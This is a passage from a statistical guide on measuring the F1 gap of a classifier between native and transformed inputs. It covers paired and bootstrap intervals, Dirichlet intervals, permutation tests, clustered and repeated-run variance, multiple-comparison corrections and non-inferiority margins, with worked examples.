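Many papers report an interval for each score and leave readers to check whether the two overlap. In the worked example, the native interval runs from 0.757 to 0.843 and the transformed one from 0.733 to 0.823. Because these overlap, a reader might conclude that the transformation made no difference.

The two separate intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 1.96 times the sum of the two standard errors, which is 0.088 here. The paired interval excludes zero once the gap exceeds 0.036. With about the same number of flips, the paired interval for a loss of 0.06 would exclude zero, but the separate intervals would still overlap by a wide margin. Requiring no overlap is too strict even with independent samples, where a gap of 0.062 would be enough for the interval for the difference to exclude zero.

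If two 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference is statistically significant, however the scores are correlated. Yuan and Jiang use that fact to rank classifiers, with intervals widened to allow for several comparisons at once. But if the intervals overlap, the difference may or may not be significant. In their data, random forest had an F0.5 of 0.274 and a nearest-neighbour classifier had 0.248, with overlapping intervals, so the ranking of those two remains unresolved until someone computes an interval for the difference. Treating overlap as evidence of no difference is especially harmful when people want to show that a classifier is robust, because it can hide real losses.

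### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the algebra with simulation, using the test set as a stand-in for the source. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, write out the paired version for F1, which they used to compare ways of training a model. For two test conditions it works as follows:

1. For each item, store the correct label, the native prediction and the transformed prediction.
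2. Draw n items at random with replacement, where n is the size of the test set. Some items will appear several times and others not at all. Each draw brings along the label and both predictions.
3. Compute both F1 scores on the redrawn set and subtract.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 10,000.
5. Sort the gaps. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the limits of the 95% interval.

In the worked example, the interval should be close to the one from the formula, −0.014 to 0.058. The percentiles have random error, with a standard deviation of about 0.0016 after 1,000 repetitions and 0.0005 after 10,000. The computation takes seconds, so there is little reason to stop at 1,000.

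Step 2 needs the most care. If the program draws different sets of items for the native and transformed conditions, it loses the pairing and the interval widens to about −0.040 to 0.085. Step 5 can also go wrong. The standard deviation of the 10,000 gaps is already the standard error, and dividing it by the square root of the number of repetitions produces an interval that shrinks as repetitions are added.

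Su and colleagues also compute a p-value from the same redraws. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no true difference. They count how often the redrawn gap is zero or below and how often it is zero or above. They then add one to each count, divide each by the number of repetitions plus one, and double the smaller result. With 1,000 repetitions, the p-value cannot fall below about 0.002.

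The bootstrap's main advantage is that it needs no new derivation when the score changes. The same five steps work for macro-F1, a relative loss, or a gap with a re-tuned threshold (as long as the tuning items stay outside the test set). Its main weakness is that a redraw can contain only items from the original sample. If no positive item flipped in that sample, none will flip in any redraw, however likely a flip was.

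### A Bayesian interval

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. The central 95% of the posterior is a 95% credible interval. Under the model and the prior, the true value lies inside this interval with 95% probability. People often wrongly interpret a confidence interval this way.

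*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives a method for a single F1 score that takes a few lines of code. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using 1.96 standard errors.) The method treats the four counts TP, FP, FN and TN as draws from a source with four unknown proportions. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for proportions that add up to one. Its four parameters are all set to 1, which makes every combination of proportions equally plausible before the data are seen. The posterior is also Dirichlet, with parameters equal to the counts plus 1. The program draws 2,000 sets of proportions from the posterior, computes F1 for each, and takes percentiles of those F1 values to get the interval.

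The recipe extends naturally to the gap, although Bowyer and colleagues do not apply it there. The four cells become the eight rows of the table above, one for each combination of label and two predictions:

1. Count the items in each of the eight cells.
2. Add 0.5 to each count.
3. Draw a set of eight proportions from the Dirichlet distribution with those parameters.
4. Add up the cells to get the true positives, false positives and false negatives in each condition, compute both F1 scores and subtract.
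5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

The value is 0.5 because each of the original four cells is split in two. The two halves add up to 1, so each condition on its own has exactly the prior that Bowyer and colleagues use. For the worked example, the interval is about −0.015 to 0.059, almost the same as before.

Unlike the bootstrap, the Dirichlet method gives an interval with nonzero width even when no predictions flip. Suppose all 1,000 predictions were identical in the two conditions. The paired standard error and every bootstrap gap would be zero, wrongly suggesting certainty that the transformation never matters. Zero flips among 200 positives is compatible with a true flip rate of about 1.5%. The Dirichlet interval would extend a little under 0.01 either side of zero.

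The added halves matter mainly when positives are few. In each condition they add one true positive, one false positive and one false negative, which moves F1 towards 0.5 and the gap towards zero. With 16 true positives, 4 false positives and 4 false negatives, F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.77. Adding 1 to each of the eight cells instead would lower it to 0.75. Under the prior, a flip is also as likely as two matching predictions, which is strange for most classifiers and tends to widen the interval when the sample is small. An evaluator with few positives should therefore run the method with two different priors and report both intervals if they differ noticeably.

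### The paired permutation test

A permutation test checks only whether chance alone could have produced a gap this large if the transformation had no effect. In that case, the condition labels on each item's two predictions would be interchangeable. The test therefore swaps each item's two predictions with probability one half, recomputes the gap, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of swapped data sets whose gap is at least as far from zero as the observed gap.

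Swapping two identical predictions changes nothing, so only the flips affect the result. In the worked example, 26 flips are on positives, and 16 of them go against the transformed condition. Another 26 are on negatives, and 14 of those go against it. Computing the gap for every possible combination of swaps gives a p-value of 0.24. This means that if each flip were equally likely to go either way, a gap of at least 0.022 in either direction would occur about a quarter of the time.

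The test needs no normal approximation, so it remains valid with very few items. But it does not give an interval, so a p-value of 0.24 does not show how large the loss could be.

The test's null hypothesis is also stronger than "the true gap is zero", because it requires the two conditions to be interchangeable for every item. Suppose a transformation makes the classifier flag more items of both classes, raising true positives from 160 to 170 and false positives from 40 to 55. F1 is 0.800 both times, but recall has risen and precision has fallen, so the null hypothesis is false. The test would rarely detect this because it measures only the gap in F1. Separate tests of recall and the false-positive rate are better suited to detecting systematic changes in predictions.

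### How well the methods cover

Lam and colleagues tested coverage by simulating a million data sets for each of 18 settings, with 25 to 5,000 items and a true F1 of 0.80 or 0.32. The Wald interval covered the true F1 90% to 93% of the time with 25 items and about 94% with 100. The Wilson intervals had coverage between 94.5% and 95.4% in all settings. Clopper–Pearson, an older method, was conservative, with coverage of 97% to 98% with 25 items.

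The macro-F1 intervals of Takahashi and colleagues, described earlier, had much lower coverage in small samples. The two results are less far apart than they seem, because the rarest class in a macro-average has few relevant items. The cell probabilities in each study make it possible to work out the average number of relevant items and put the two on one scale:

| Test items | Relevant items, binary F1 (Lam and colleagues) | Coverage | Relevant items in each small class, macro-F1 (Takahashi and colleagues) | Coverage |
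|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 90.5% | 5 | 79.0% |
| 50 | 30 | 92.5% | 10 | 86.4% |
| 100 | 60 | 94.1% | 21 | 91.4% |
| 500 | 300 | 94.8% | 105 | 94.4% |

The two sets of figures form a fairly consistent series when ordered by the number of relevant items. Coverage is poor below about 20 relevant items, within two or three points of the target from 20 to 60, and close to the target above 100. The number of relevant items can't fully explain coverage, but it is a better guide than the size of the test set.

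Bowyer and colleagues tested the bootstrap and Bayesian intervals with 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. For F1, they found that the bootstrap interval was systematically too narrow, while the Bayesian interval stayed close to its stated coverage. They tested paired comparisons only for accuracy. The paired Bayesian interval also did well there, but with few items, all the non-Bayesian intervals had coverage far below the stated level. For the accuracy of a single model with 100 items, the ordinary 95% interval covered the true value 92.5% of the time.

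Bowyer and colleagues' main simulations favour the Bayesian method because they draw the true proportions from the same prior that the method assumes, which guarantees that credible intervals have the right average coverage. They were aware of this and repeated the tests with other distributions, where the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the ordinary ones. The uniform prior also produces many models with an accuracy near 0 or 1, where the normal approximation is at its worst, so the ordinary interval's coverage may be higher than 92.5% on a typical benchmark with 100 items.

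Hsu and colleagues' findings seem to contradict those of Lam and colleagues. In simulations with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.6, Hsu and colleagues found that the Wald and Wilson intervals were too wide, with coverage between 97% and 99.7%. With 150 items, 60 of them positive, the Wald interval had an average width of 0.162 and coverage of 99.3%, compared with 0.120 and 94.3% for their own method, psF1.

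The two teams disagree because they make different assumptions about sampling. Lam and colleagues let the number of positives vary from sample to sample, as it would if someone collected messages at random, while Hsu and colleagues remove this source of variation by fixing the number, as a designer would by choosing to include exactly 60 positives. Recomputing the variance with the number of positives fixed gives a width of 0.117 for their example and predicts 99.4% coverage for the Wald interval, so this assumption explains the whole difference.

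The right choice for a single score therefore depends on how the test set was collected. The choice hardly matters for the gap, because both conditions contain the same positives and their number affects both scores almost equally. In the worked example, fixing the number of positives reduces the standard error of the native F1 from 0.0219 to 0.0210 but leaves the standard error of the gap at 0.0185.

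Hsu and colleagues' interval for the difference between two scores kept its 95% coverage in their simulations, which used 50 to 1,000 items and independent predictions. One classifier's predictions under two conditions are not independent, and Hsu and colleagues warn that correlated predictions can make the interval inaccurate and reduce the test's chance of detecting a real difference (its power). For the worked example, psF1 would give an interval of about −0.038 to 0.082, more than 1.5 times as wide as the paired interval.

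One of their comparisons shows that pairing matters even without such correlation. They simulated two classifiers with F1 scores of 0.615 and 0.720 and independent predictions on the same 250 items. The permutation test detected the difference 85% of the time. A large-sample test that Takahashi's group later developed for paired designs detected it only 61% of the time, but Hsu and colleagues had set its covariance term to zero. That term is not zero here, because both scores are computed from the same positives and a sample with many positives tends to raise both. The low power therefore comes from the missing term rather than the paired test itself.

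### Which method to use

These simulations cover single F1 scores, paired accuracies and independent F1 scores, so applying them to a paired gap in F1 takes some extrapolation. The following thresholds are rough:

| Relevant items in each condition | Suggested method |
|---|---|
| Under 30 | Report the eight counts, with a Dirichlet interval under two priors |
| 30 to 100 | Dirichlet interval |
| 100 to 300 | Paired standard error or paired bootstrap, with the Dirichlet interval as a check |
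| Over 300 | Paired standard error or paired bootstrap |

For macro-F1, the class with the fewest relevant items determines which row applies. The number of flips also matters, because nearly all the variance comes from them. A test set with 2,000 relevant items but only six flips has a very lopsided sampling distribution, so the Dirichlet interval is safer there too. With fewer than about 20 flips, the method in the row for 30 to 100 items is a sensible choice even if the test set is large.

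The worked example has about 240 relevant items and 52 flips, so it falls in the third row. The standard error gives an interval of −0.014 to 0.058 and the Dirichlet method gives −0.015 to 0.059, so the choice between them makes no practical difference. When the two intervals differ by more than the gap itself, the sample is too small to support either interval.

A small test set gives a wide interval whichever method is used. At the example's flip rate, the interval would be about ±0.10 with 30 relevant items and ±0.06 with 100. Whether an interval is narrow enough depends on the margin. Tests against a margin often use a 90% interval, which here would run from −0.008 to 0.053.

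## Related items, repeated runs and many comparisons

The interval of −0.014 to 0.058 in the worked example assumes that the 1,000 items are independent. It also comes from a single run of a single classifier and does not account for other transformations the evaluator may have tried. Each of these limitations can make the results look more certain than they are.

### Items that belong together

Test items often come in groups, called clusters, such as five questions about one document or six paraphrases of one request. If a translation garbles the key term in a document, the classifier may fail on all five questions about it, and those five failures provide little more evidence than one.

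The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of items in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between two items in the same cluster. With clusters of five and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The standard error in the worked example rises from 0.0185 to 0.0185 × √1.8 = 0.0248, and the 95% interval widens to −0.026 to 0.071. The 1,000 items then carry as much information as 556 independent ones. If items in a cluster always behaved identically, they would carry only as much as 200.

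For an F1 gap, ρ is the correlation between the items' differences in contribution, which are listed in the eight-row table of the previous section. Nearly all the variance comes from flips, so ρ is high when flips in the same direction tend to occur in the same documents. A document that is equally hard in both conditions adds little to ρ, because pairing cancels its difficulty. Clustering may therefore widen the interval for a gap less than it widens the interval for a single score.

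For single scores the effect can be large. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests, with and without allowing for clusters. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 maths problems in ten languages each. The scores are averages over questions and not F1 over a test set. The last two columns below follow from Miller's ratios and the average cluster size, so they are approximate:

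| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ usual standard error | Equivalent independent questions | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,900 | 0.09 |

Even a small correlation within clusters can widen the interval considerably when the clusters are large. Takahashi and colleagues illustrate their interval for macro-F1 with a program that assigns each 30-second stretch of a night's recording to one of five sleep stages. For 59,066 stretches and a macro-F1 of 0.805, the 95% interval runs from 0.801 to 0.809. The formula treats all the stretches as independent, but they come from only 62 people, about 950 stretches each. With a within-person correlation of 0.01, the design effect would be about 10.5 and the interval would run from 0.792 to 0.818. With a correlation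 of 0.05, it would run from about 0.777 to 0.833.

Takahashi and colleagues take the non-overlapping intervals as further evidence that this program beats three others, the best of which has a macro-F1 of 0.772. The program may still be better, since all four classified nearly the same recordings, but checking this would require comparing the programs person by person.

### Redrawing whole clusters

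The remedy is to sample whole clusters instead of single items. In the paired bootstrap, this means drawing documents with replacement, and the other steps stay the same. The Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes a bootstrap of this kind.

The standard-error formula needs only one extra step: the evaluator adds up the items' differences in contribution within each cluster before squaring. The evaluator then squares the cluster totals, sums the squares and takes the square root. This method handles clusters of unequal size and doesn't require an estimate of ρ.

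Deciding what counts as a cluster takes some knowledge of the data. When Yu and colleagues tested language models on altered French questions, they redrew whole passages for a reading-comprehension set. For a set on word meanings, they redrew groups of questions that shared a word or a source sentence. For the other five sets, they redrew single questions. They also never split a passage or group of questions between the tuning data and the test data.

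Paraphrases need the same treatment. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asked each of 30 questions in six wordings. The bootstrap resamples the 30 questions rather than the 180 wordings.

The number of clusters then determines how far to trust the interval. Bowyer and colleagues warn against normal-approximation intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points, and 1,000 items from 20 documents are closer to 20 data points than to 1,000. With ten clusters, replacing 1.96 with 2.26 (from the t distribution with nine degrees of freedom) partly corrects the problem. Collecting more documents is better than adding questions about the same ones.

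### Randomness from run to run

A second run of the same test can give a different gap. A language model may sample its words at random, training starts from random values, and a paraphrasing program may produce a different paraphrase each time.

The basic paired interval includes this randomness if each answer varies independently of the others, because the variation is then already part of the spread between items. It does not include variation from a random event that affects every item, such as the training of the classifier or the choice of translation program, because a single run contains only one outcome of that event.

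Averaging several answers per item reduces the independent part of the variance, which comes from randomness in the model's answers. In an example from Miller, a model answers right-or-wrong questions whose difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. This randomness accounts for two thirds of the variance of the average score, so averaging two answers per question cuts the variance by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. Averaging helps more when estimating the difference between two conditions. If question difficulty has a correlation of 0.5 between the conditions, pairing removes half the variance due to difficulty, and randomness in the answers makes up four fifths of the remaining variance.

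The evaluator should compute F1 for each run and average the scores. Taking a majority vote over the answers would test a different classifier. If each of 1,000 items is answered ten times, the ten answers to an item form a cluster, and it would be a mistake to treat the answers as 10,000 independent items.

A model's temperature controls how randomly it picks words. Miller advises against setting it to zero to remove the randomness, unless zero is the setting of interest. In a similar example, doing so triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. An estimate from a single answer per question is then no more precise than before, and repeating the questions no longer helps.

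### Rerunning the native condition

Setting the temperature to zero, so that a model always takes the most probable next word, does not guarantee identical answers. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, gave the same unaltered questions to the same models twice at this setting, and 7.5% of the answers changed between right and wrong. They attribute this to how the software batches questions and to the varying order of its arithmetic.

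Such a native-against-native rerun shows how many predictions flip from noise alone. In the worked example, 52 of the 1,000 predictions flip. Suppose a second native run flipped 30, half of them on positives. By the approximation in the previous section, the F1 gap between the two native runs would have a standard error of 0.014, which gives a 95% range of about ±0.027 around zero. The observed gap of 0.022 is inside that range. Without the rerun, an evaluator might attribute all 52 flips to the transformation, when more than half could be noise.

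The evaluator shouldn't subtract the rerun's gap from the measured one, because the rerun's true gap is zero and subtracting an estimate of it only adds noise. Subtracting the 30 flips from the 52 gives a rough idea of how many the transformation caused, though noise and the transformation can affect the same item. The transformed condition may also be noisier than the native one, so the evaluator should rerun it too. An ordinary trained classifier with fixed weights will usually give zero flips when rerun, but this doesn't show how much the gap would change if someone retrained it.

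Kaplan runs a similar check on the whole measuring procedure by drawing two independent samples from the same model and confirming that the measured difference is close to zero.

### Variation over items and variation over runs

If retraining matters, the variance of the average gap has two main parts. One comes from the choice of items and shrinks as the test set grows. The other comes from differences between runs and shrinks only with more runs. Suppose that the true gap of the classifier in the worked example varies between trainings with a standard deviation of 0.02. Then the 95% interval would extend this far on each side:

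| | 1 training run | 5 training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | ±0.053 | ±0.040 |
| 10,000 items | ±0.041 | ±0.021 |

With one run, no number of items could bring the figure below ±0.039. (The table treats the standard deviation of 0.02 as known. Estimating it from only five runs would add further uncertainty.)

A two-level bootstrap covers both parts. The version below adapts a procedure from Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, which they use to compare two training methods:

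1. Train the classifier R times, and score every item in both conditions each time.
2. Draw R of the runs at random with replacement.
3. Draw items with replacement, or whole clusters if there are any. Use the same draw for every selected run and for both conditions.
4. Compute the F1 gap for each selected run and average the gaps.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

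Knopov and Shvai tested the coverage of their version in simulations, using AUROC (the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative) instead of F1. When runs differed a lot, nominal 95% intervals from redrawing only the items contained the true difference about 53% of the time. Averaging more runs did not help, because it only narrowed those intervals. The two-level intervals contained the true difference 83.5% of the time with two runs and 94% to 95% of the time with five to eight.

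The two-level bootstrap can also give intervals that are too wide. If most of the noise is specific to one item in one run, as when a language model answers at random, redrawing both runs and items counts that noise about three times. In this case, coverage rose to between 98% and 100%. For a fixed model with noisy answers, it is better to average over the runs and redraw only the items.

Hu and colleagues tested five language models on spoken and typed questions. They built 17 alterations, eleven imitating dictated text and six imitating typing errors, and applied them to six benchmarks at five random seeds. Each seed determined which 200 questions they drew from a benchmark and how a rewriting model turned them into speech. They measured the loss of accuracy (not F1) for each seed and computed a 95% interval from the five losses. This interval includes variation from the choice of questions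 and from the rewriting, but not from retraining the models. For HumanEval, they used all 164 programming problems at every seed, so the interval doesn't include variation from the choice of problems.

The intervals described so far therefore cover different things:

| Interval | New items | New random answers | Retraining | New rewritings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired interval from one run | Yes | Yes | No | By the same rewriter |
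| Interval from several trainings, same items | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hu and colleagues' five seeds | Yes, except HumanEval | Yes | No | By the same rewriter |
| Two-level bootstrap over trainings and items | Yes | Yes | Yes | By the same rewriter |

Retraining is essential for a claim that a training method produces robust classifiers, but irrelevant to a claim about one finished classifier. None of the intervals accounts for a change of rewriter, which can affect the results. When Hu and colleagues had a second model tidy up the dictated text, the average loss on HumanEval was 11.0 points instead of 6.3, though it hardly changed on grade-school maths (6.4 instead of 6.6).

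Casual speech lowered accuracy in most of their tests. Of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, 21 had an interval that contained only losses and one had an interval that contained only gains. Their finding that hitting a neighbouring key lowers the score by 0.55 points less than typing an arbitrary letter (t = 2.37, p < 0.05) is less secure. The test treated the 25 combinations of model and seed as independent, but all five models saw the same questions at each seed. A correlation of only 0.08 within those groups of five would raise the p-value above 0.05.

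### Where "40 to 60% too small" comes from

Kaplan writes that the standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, citing Messing (2026), *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. That range matches two results in the paper's April 2026 version, where the usual standard error was 57% too small on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 43% too small on a safety test. A later version gives 53% to 70% for its safety and ideology tasks.

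In the safety test, three language models judged whether each of 141 responses was safe, using five versions of the instructions. About 44% of the variance came from judges disagreeing over particular responses, and under 5% came from the wording of the instructions. The usual interval, based on one judge and one wording, contained the true value 80% of the time. Neither clustered items nor any property of F1 caused this low coverage. For MMLU, the larger standard error allows for the choice of prompt and the choice of model under test, but the choice of model is irrelevant to a claim about one model.

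So an evaluator can't use these percentages to decide how much to widen the interval for an F1 gap. A test set with known correct labels has no judge, and when there is a judge, using the same one in both conditions cancels any leniency that applies equally to both. The finding is more relevant when the classifier is a language model following a prompt. An evaluator can then run both conditions with several wordings of the prompt and treat the wordings as the runs in a two-level bootstrap.

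### Many transformations and models

Evaluators usually test several transformations or several models. If they run ten independent comparisons at the 5% significance level and every true gap is zero, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Choosing which result to report causes a similar problem. Suppose ten transformations all have a true gap of 0.022, and the evaluator estimates each gap on separate items with a standard error of 0.0185. On average, the largest of the ten estimates will be about 0.051 and the smallest about −0.006. Someone who reports only the smallest will appear to have found a transformation that does no harm. Kaplan avoided this kind of selection by writing new questions after a preliminary run on seven traits showed the clearest changes in two of them. The main results for those two traits come only from the new questions.

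The Holm correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or below, even if the comparisons are related. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With k comparisons, the smallest is multiplied by k, the next by k − 1, and so on, and no adjusted value may be lower than the one before it. Here is the worked example, with its p-value of 0.24, alongside three invented transformations:

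| Transformation | p-value | Multiplied by | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0.004 | 4 | 0.016 |
| Missing accents | 0.012 | 3 | 0.036 |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 2 | 0.060 |
| Worked example | 0.240 | 1 | 0.240 |

Paraphrasing would have counted as a significant loss on its own, but after the correction it does not.

Yu and colleagues applied the Holm correction to 48 tests, covering six models, two intensities of editing and four measures. To be significant, the smallest p-value therefore had to be below 0.05/48, or about 0.00104. They used 10,000 redraws, which allow p-values down to 0.0001. With 1,000 redraws, the smallest possible p-value would have been about 0.001, only just below the threshold.

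After the Holm correction, 12 of the 48 changes were significant, but only two of these were losses of accuracy. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of model and intensity. The correction shows which individual losses the data establish, but it can miss a small loss that most models share. The 12 falls are not independent evidence, because every model answered the same questions and the heavier edits include the lighter ones. A single test of the average loss over the six models would check directly for a shared effect.

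Yu and colleagues did not adjust their confidence intervals for the number of comparisons. Their comparison of three kinds of edit has 36 intervals, so one or two of them probably miss the true value. A simple adjustment for ten gaps is to use 99.5% intervals instead of 95% ones. The interval in the worked example would then run from −0.030 to 0.074.

The correction has to count every comparison made, including those the evaluator doesn't report. Chandrahas reanalysed the published accuracy of nine language models on MMLU and corrected for all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o, whose uncorrected p-value would be about 0.03. Chandrahas had only the totals, so these tests are unpaired, and a paired analysis might well find a significant difference in some of the three pairs.

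No correction for the number of tests is needed, however, when the evaluator wants to show that every gap lies within a margin. If even one gap is too large, the claim is false, and the evaluator will make it only if the test for that gap wrongly passes. The chance of that is at most 5%, however many other tests there are.

Passing every test is difficult even when the true gaps are acceptable. If each of ten independent tests then has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all ten pass is 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11. Raising that to 80% would require a 98% chance for each test, which takes roughly twice as many items. Gaps measured on the same items tend to rise and fall together, so the chance of passing all ten is usually somewhat higher than 0.11. If only seven of the ten tests pass and an evaluator then claims robustness for those seven, the evaluator has selected among the results, so the claim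 needs a correction for multiple comparisons.

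## Showing that a gap is smaller than a stated margin

To show that a loss in F1 is acceptably small, an evaluator has to state how large a loss is acceptable and then rule out anything larger. Finding that the transformation had no significant effect isn't enough to call the classifier robust, because an interval that contains zero can also contain losses above that limit. In the worked example, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.014 to 0.058, so it contains both zero and 0.05, a loss that would take F1 from 0.80 to 0.75. The narrower 90% interval, from −0.008 to 0.053, doesn't exclude that loss either.

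### Why a nonsignificant gap is weak evidence

A significance test starts from the assumption that there is no gap, and a small test set rarely provides enough evidence to reject it. With 100 items at the example's flip rate, the 95% interval would extend 0.115 on either side of the estimate, and a true loss of 0.10 would be nonsignificant more than half the time. If "no significant difference" counted as robustness, testing on fewer items would make robustness easier to demonstrate.

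Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of "null results"*, reanalysed experiments that had reported no effect and were repeated by the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology. One of the project's criteria counted a replication as successful if neither the original study nor the repeat had a significant result, and 11 of 15 met it. Pawel and colleagues instead required both studies to exclude effects larger than 0.74 standard deviations, a generous limit, and only 4 of the 15 passed. In one of the 11 successes under the first criterion, both studies had estimated an effect larger than the limit, but their samples were so small that neither estimate was significant. For 11 replications to pass the stricter test, the limit would have to exceed two standard deviations.

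The same problem arises in tests of language models. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, gave models 436 textbook problems and versions with new numbers or new wording. No model showed a significant gap in accuracy (not F1) after a correction for multiple comparisons, which makes a gap less likely to count as significant. They call the finding a "bounded null" and don't take it as proof that familiarity with the textbook problems gives no advantage. But their abstract describes performance under both changes as robust.

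### How the test works

The remedy is to reverse the burden of proof. The evaluator starts from the hypothesis that the gap is too large and tries to reject it:

1. Before seeing any results, choose the margin m, the largest gap that will count as negligible. Also choose between a non-inferiority test, which limits only the loss, and an equivalence test, which limits changes in both directions.
2. Measure the gap and compute its 90% confidence interval. With the bootstrap, the limits are the 5th and 95th percentiles.
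3. For non-inferiority, check whether the upper end of the interval is below m.
4. For equivalence, check whether the whole interval lies between −m and m.

With a margin of 0.03, the worked example fails both tests because the upper end of its interval is 0.053. The data can't rule out a true loss greater than 0.03, but they don't show that the loss is that large.

The 90% interval gives an error rate of 5% because each end corresponds to a one-sided test. One tests whether the gap is below m, and the other tests whether it is above −m. The evaluator can claim equivalence only if both tests pass. If the true gap is m or more, the first test passes at most 5% of the time, and the same holds for the second test if the true gap is −m or less. The true gap can't be beyond both limits at once, so the two error rates don't add up. In the worked example the p-values are 0.34 and 0.002, and the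 p-value for equivalence is the larger one, 0.34.

Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends the stricter rule of using the 95% interval for both kinds of claim. This lowers the error rate to 2.5%, but the worked example would then need about a quarter more items.

Most claims of robustness need only a non-inferiority test, since few people object if a classifier does better on transformed inputs. An equivalence test is needed when a gain would also be a problem. For example, if a company compares classifiers on translated test sets instead of native ones, translations that make the items easier would mislead it as much as translations that make them harder. The limits on loss and gain can differ. The formulas in *Equivalence Tests*, a primer on the method, have separate lower and upper bounds, so an evaluator could accept a loss of up to 0.03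 in F1 and a gain of up to 0.05.

### Four possible outcomes

An evaluator can test the same gap against zero and against the margin. The table uses a margin of 0.03 in both directions. The last row is the worked example, and the others are invented.

| Gap | 95% interval | Excludes zero? | 90% interval | Within ±0.03? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | −0.016 to 0.024 | No | −0.012 to 0.020 | Yes | Negligible, and possibly zero |
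| 0.012 | 0.002 to 0.022 | Yes | 0.004 to 0.020 | Yes | A real loss, but negligible |
| 0.040 | 0.020 to 0.060 | Yes | 0.024 to 0.056 | No | A real loss that may be too large |
| 0.022 | −0.014 to 0.058 | No | −0.008 to 0.053 | No | Inconclusive |

The gap of 0.012 is both statistically significant and smaller than the margin, which is possible because a large enough test set will detect even a trivial loss. At the worked example's flip rate, an interval that narrow would take about 13,700 items. For the gap of 0.040, the data show a loss but not whether it exceeds the margin. If the whole interval lay above 0.03, the data would show that the loss is too large.

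Inconclusive results are common. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) applied both kinds of test, with a margin of two percentage points, to 1,707 published comparisons of accuracy between language models and their compressed versions. About 71% were inconclusive. Singh's counts imply that only 11 showed a difference that was both statistically clear and within the margin.

### Where a margin comes from

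A margin in F1 is hard for most people to judge until it is translated into errors. In the worked example, a margin of 0.03 allows F1 to fall from 0.80 to 0.77. If the 40 false positives stay the same, F1 is 2TP/(TP + 240), which reaches 0.77 when TP is about 150. The margin therefore allows about ten more misses among the 200 positives, a fall in recall from 0.80 to 0.75. For a service that receives 20,000 harmful messages a month, that means missing 1,000 more of them. People who know how much harm a missed message does can judge whether that is acceptable.

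The same margin also allows about 16 more false positives with no extra misses, or 20 more misses if false positives fall by 16. These changes lower F1 by about the same amount, but they may not matter equally to the classifier's users. In a screen for suicidal messages, 20 more misses would be far worse than 16 more false positives, so it makes sense to set a separate margin for recall. In the worked example, recall falls by 0.03, with a 90% interval from −0.012 to 0.072, so the data don't rule out 14 more misses per 200 positives.

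Another way to choose the margin is to work out how large a gap would change a decision. Knopov and Shvai compared two ways of training a model and chose a margin of 0.01 in AUROC, because a smaller gain would not have justified the work of implementing and tuning the newer method. Similarly, a team might decide to train a separate classifier for translated messages only if F1 fell by more than 0.03. The margin also depends on the available alternatives. If a simple keyword filter has an F1 of 0.77 on the transformed inputs, and a drop of 0.03 would leave the classifier no better than the filter, the margin should be smaller.

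Krishnamachari considers a margin based on a service target, a budget or a known noise floor more defensible than a round number. The noise floor is the variation between reruns of the same condition. If F1 varies by 0.02 between training runs and the developers accept that, a margin of 0.005 for the transformation would be oddly strict. But the noise in a test score also depends on the number of items, so a margin equal to that noise would be widest for the smallest and least informative test sets.

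A margin also applies to only one score. In the worked example, accuracy falls by 0.008, with a 90% interval from −0.004 to 0.020, so the predictions pass the test at a margin of 0.03 in accuracy even though they fail it at a margin of 0.03 in binary F1. The accuracy margin is much looser because it allows 30 more errors in 1,000 items. If all of them were misses, recall would fall from 0.80 to 0.65.

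### Margins chosen after the results

The 5% error rate holds only if the margin doesn't depend on the results. An evaluator who knows that the upper end of the interval is 0.053 can find reasons for a margin of 0.055, and would have picked a larger one if the upper end had been higher, so the test would pass whatever the data were.

The evaluator can still validly report an exclusion bound, the smallest margin at which the test would have passed. In the worked example the bound is 0.053, so the evaluator can rule out a larger loss at the 5% level. This doesn't show that a loss of 0.053 is negligible, because every data set gives some exclusion bound. With the same gap and 100 items, the bound would be about 0.12.

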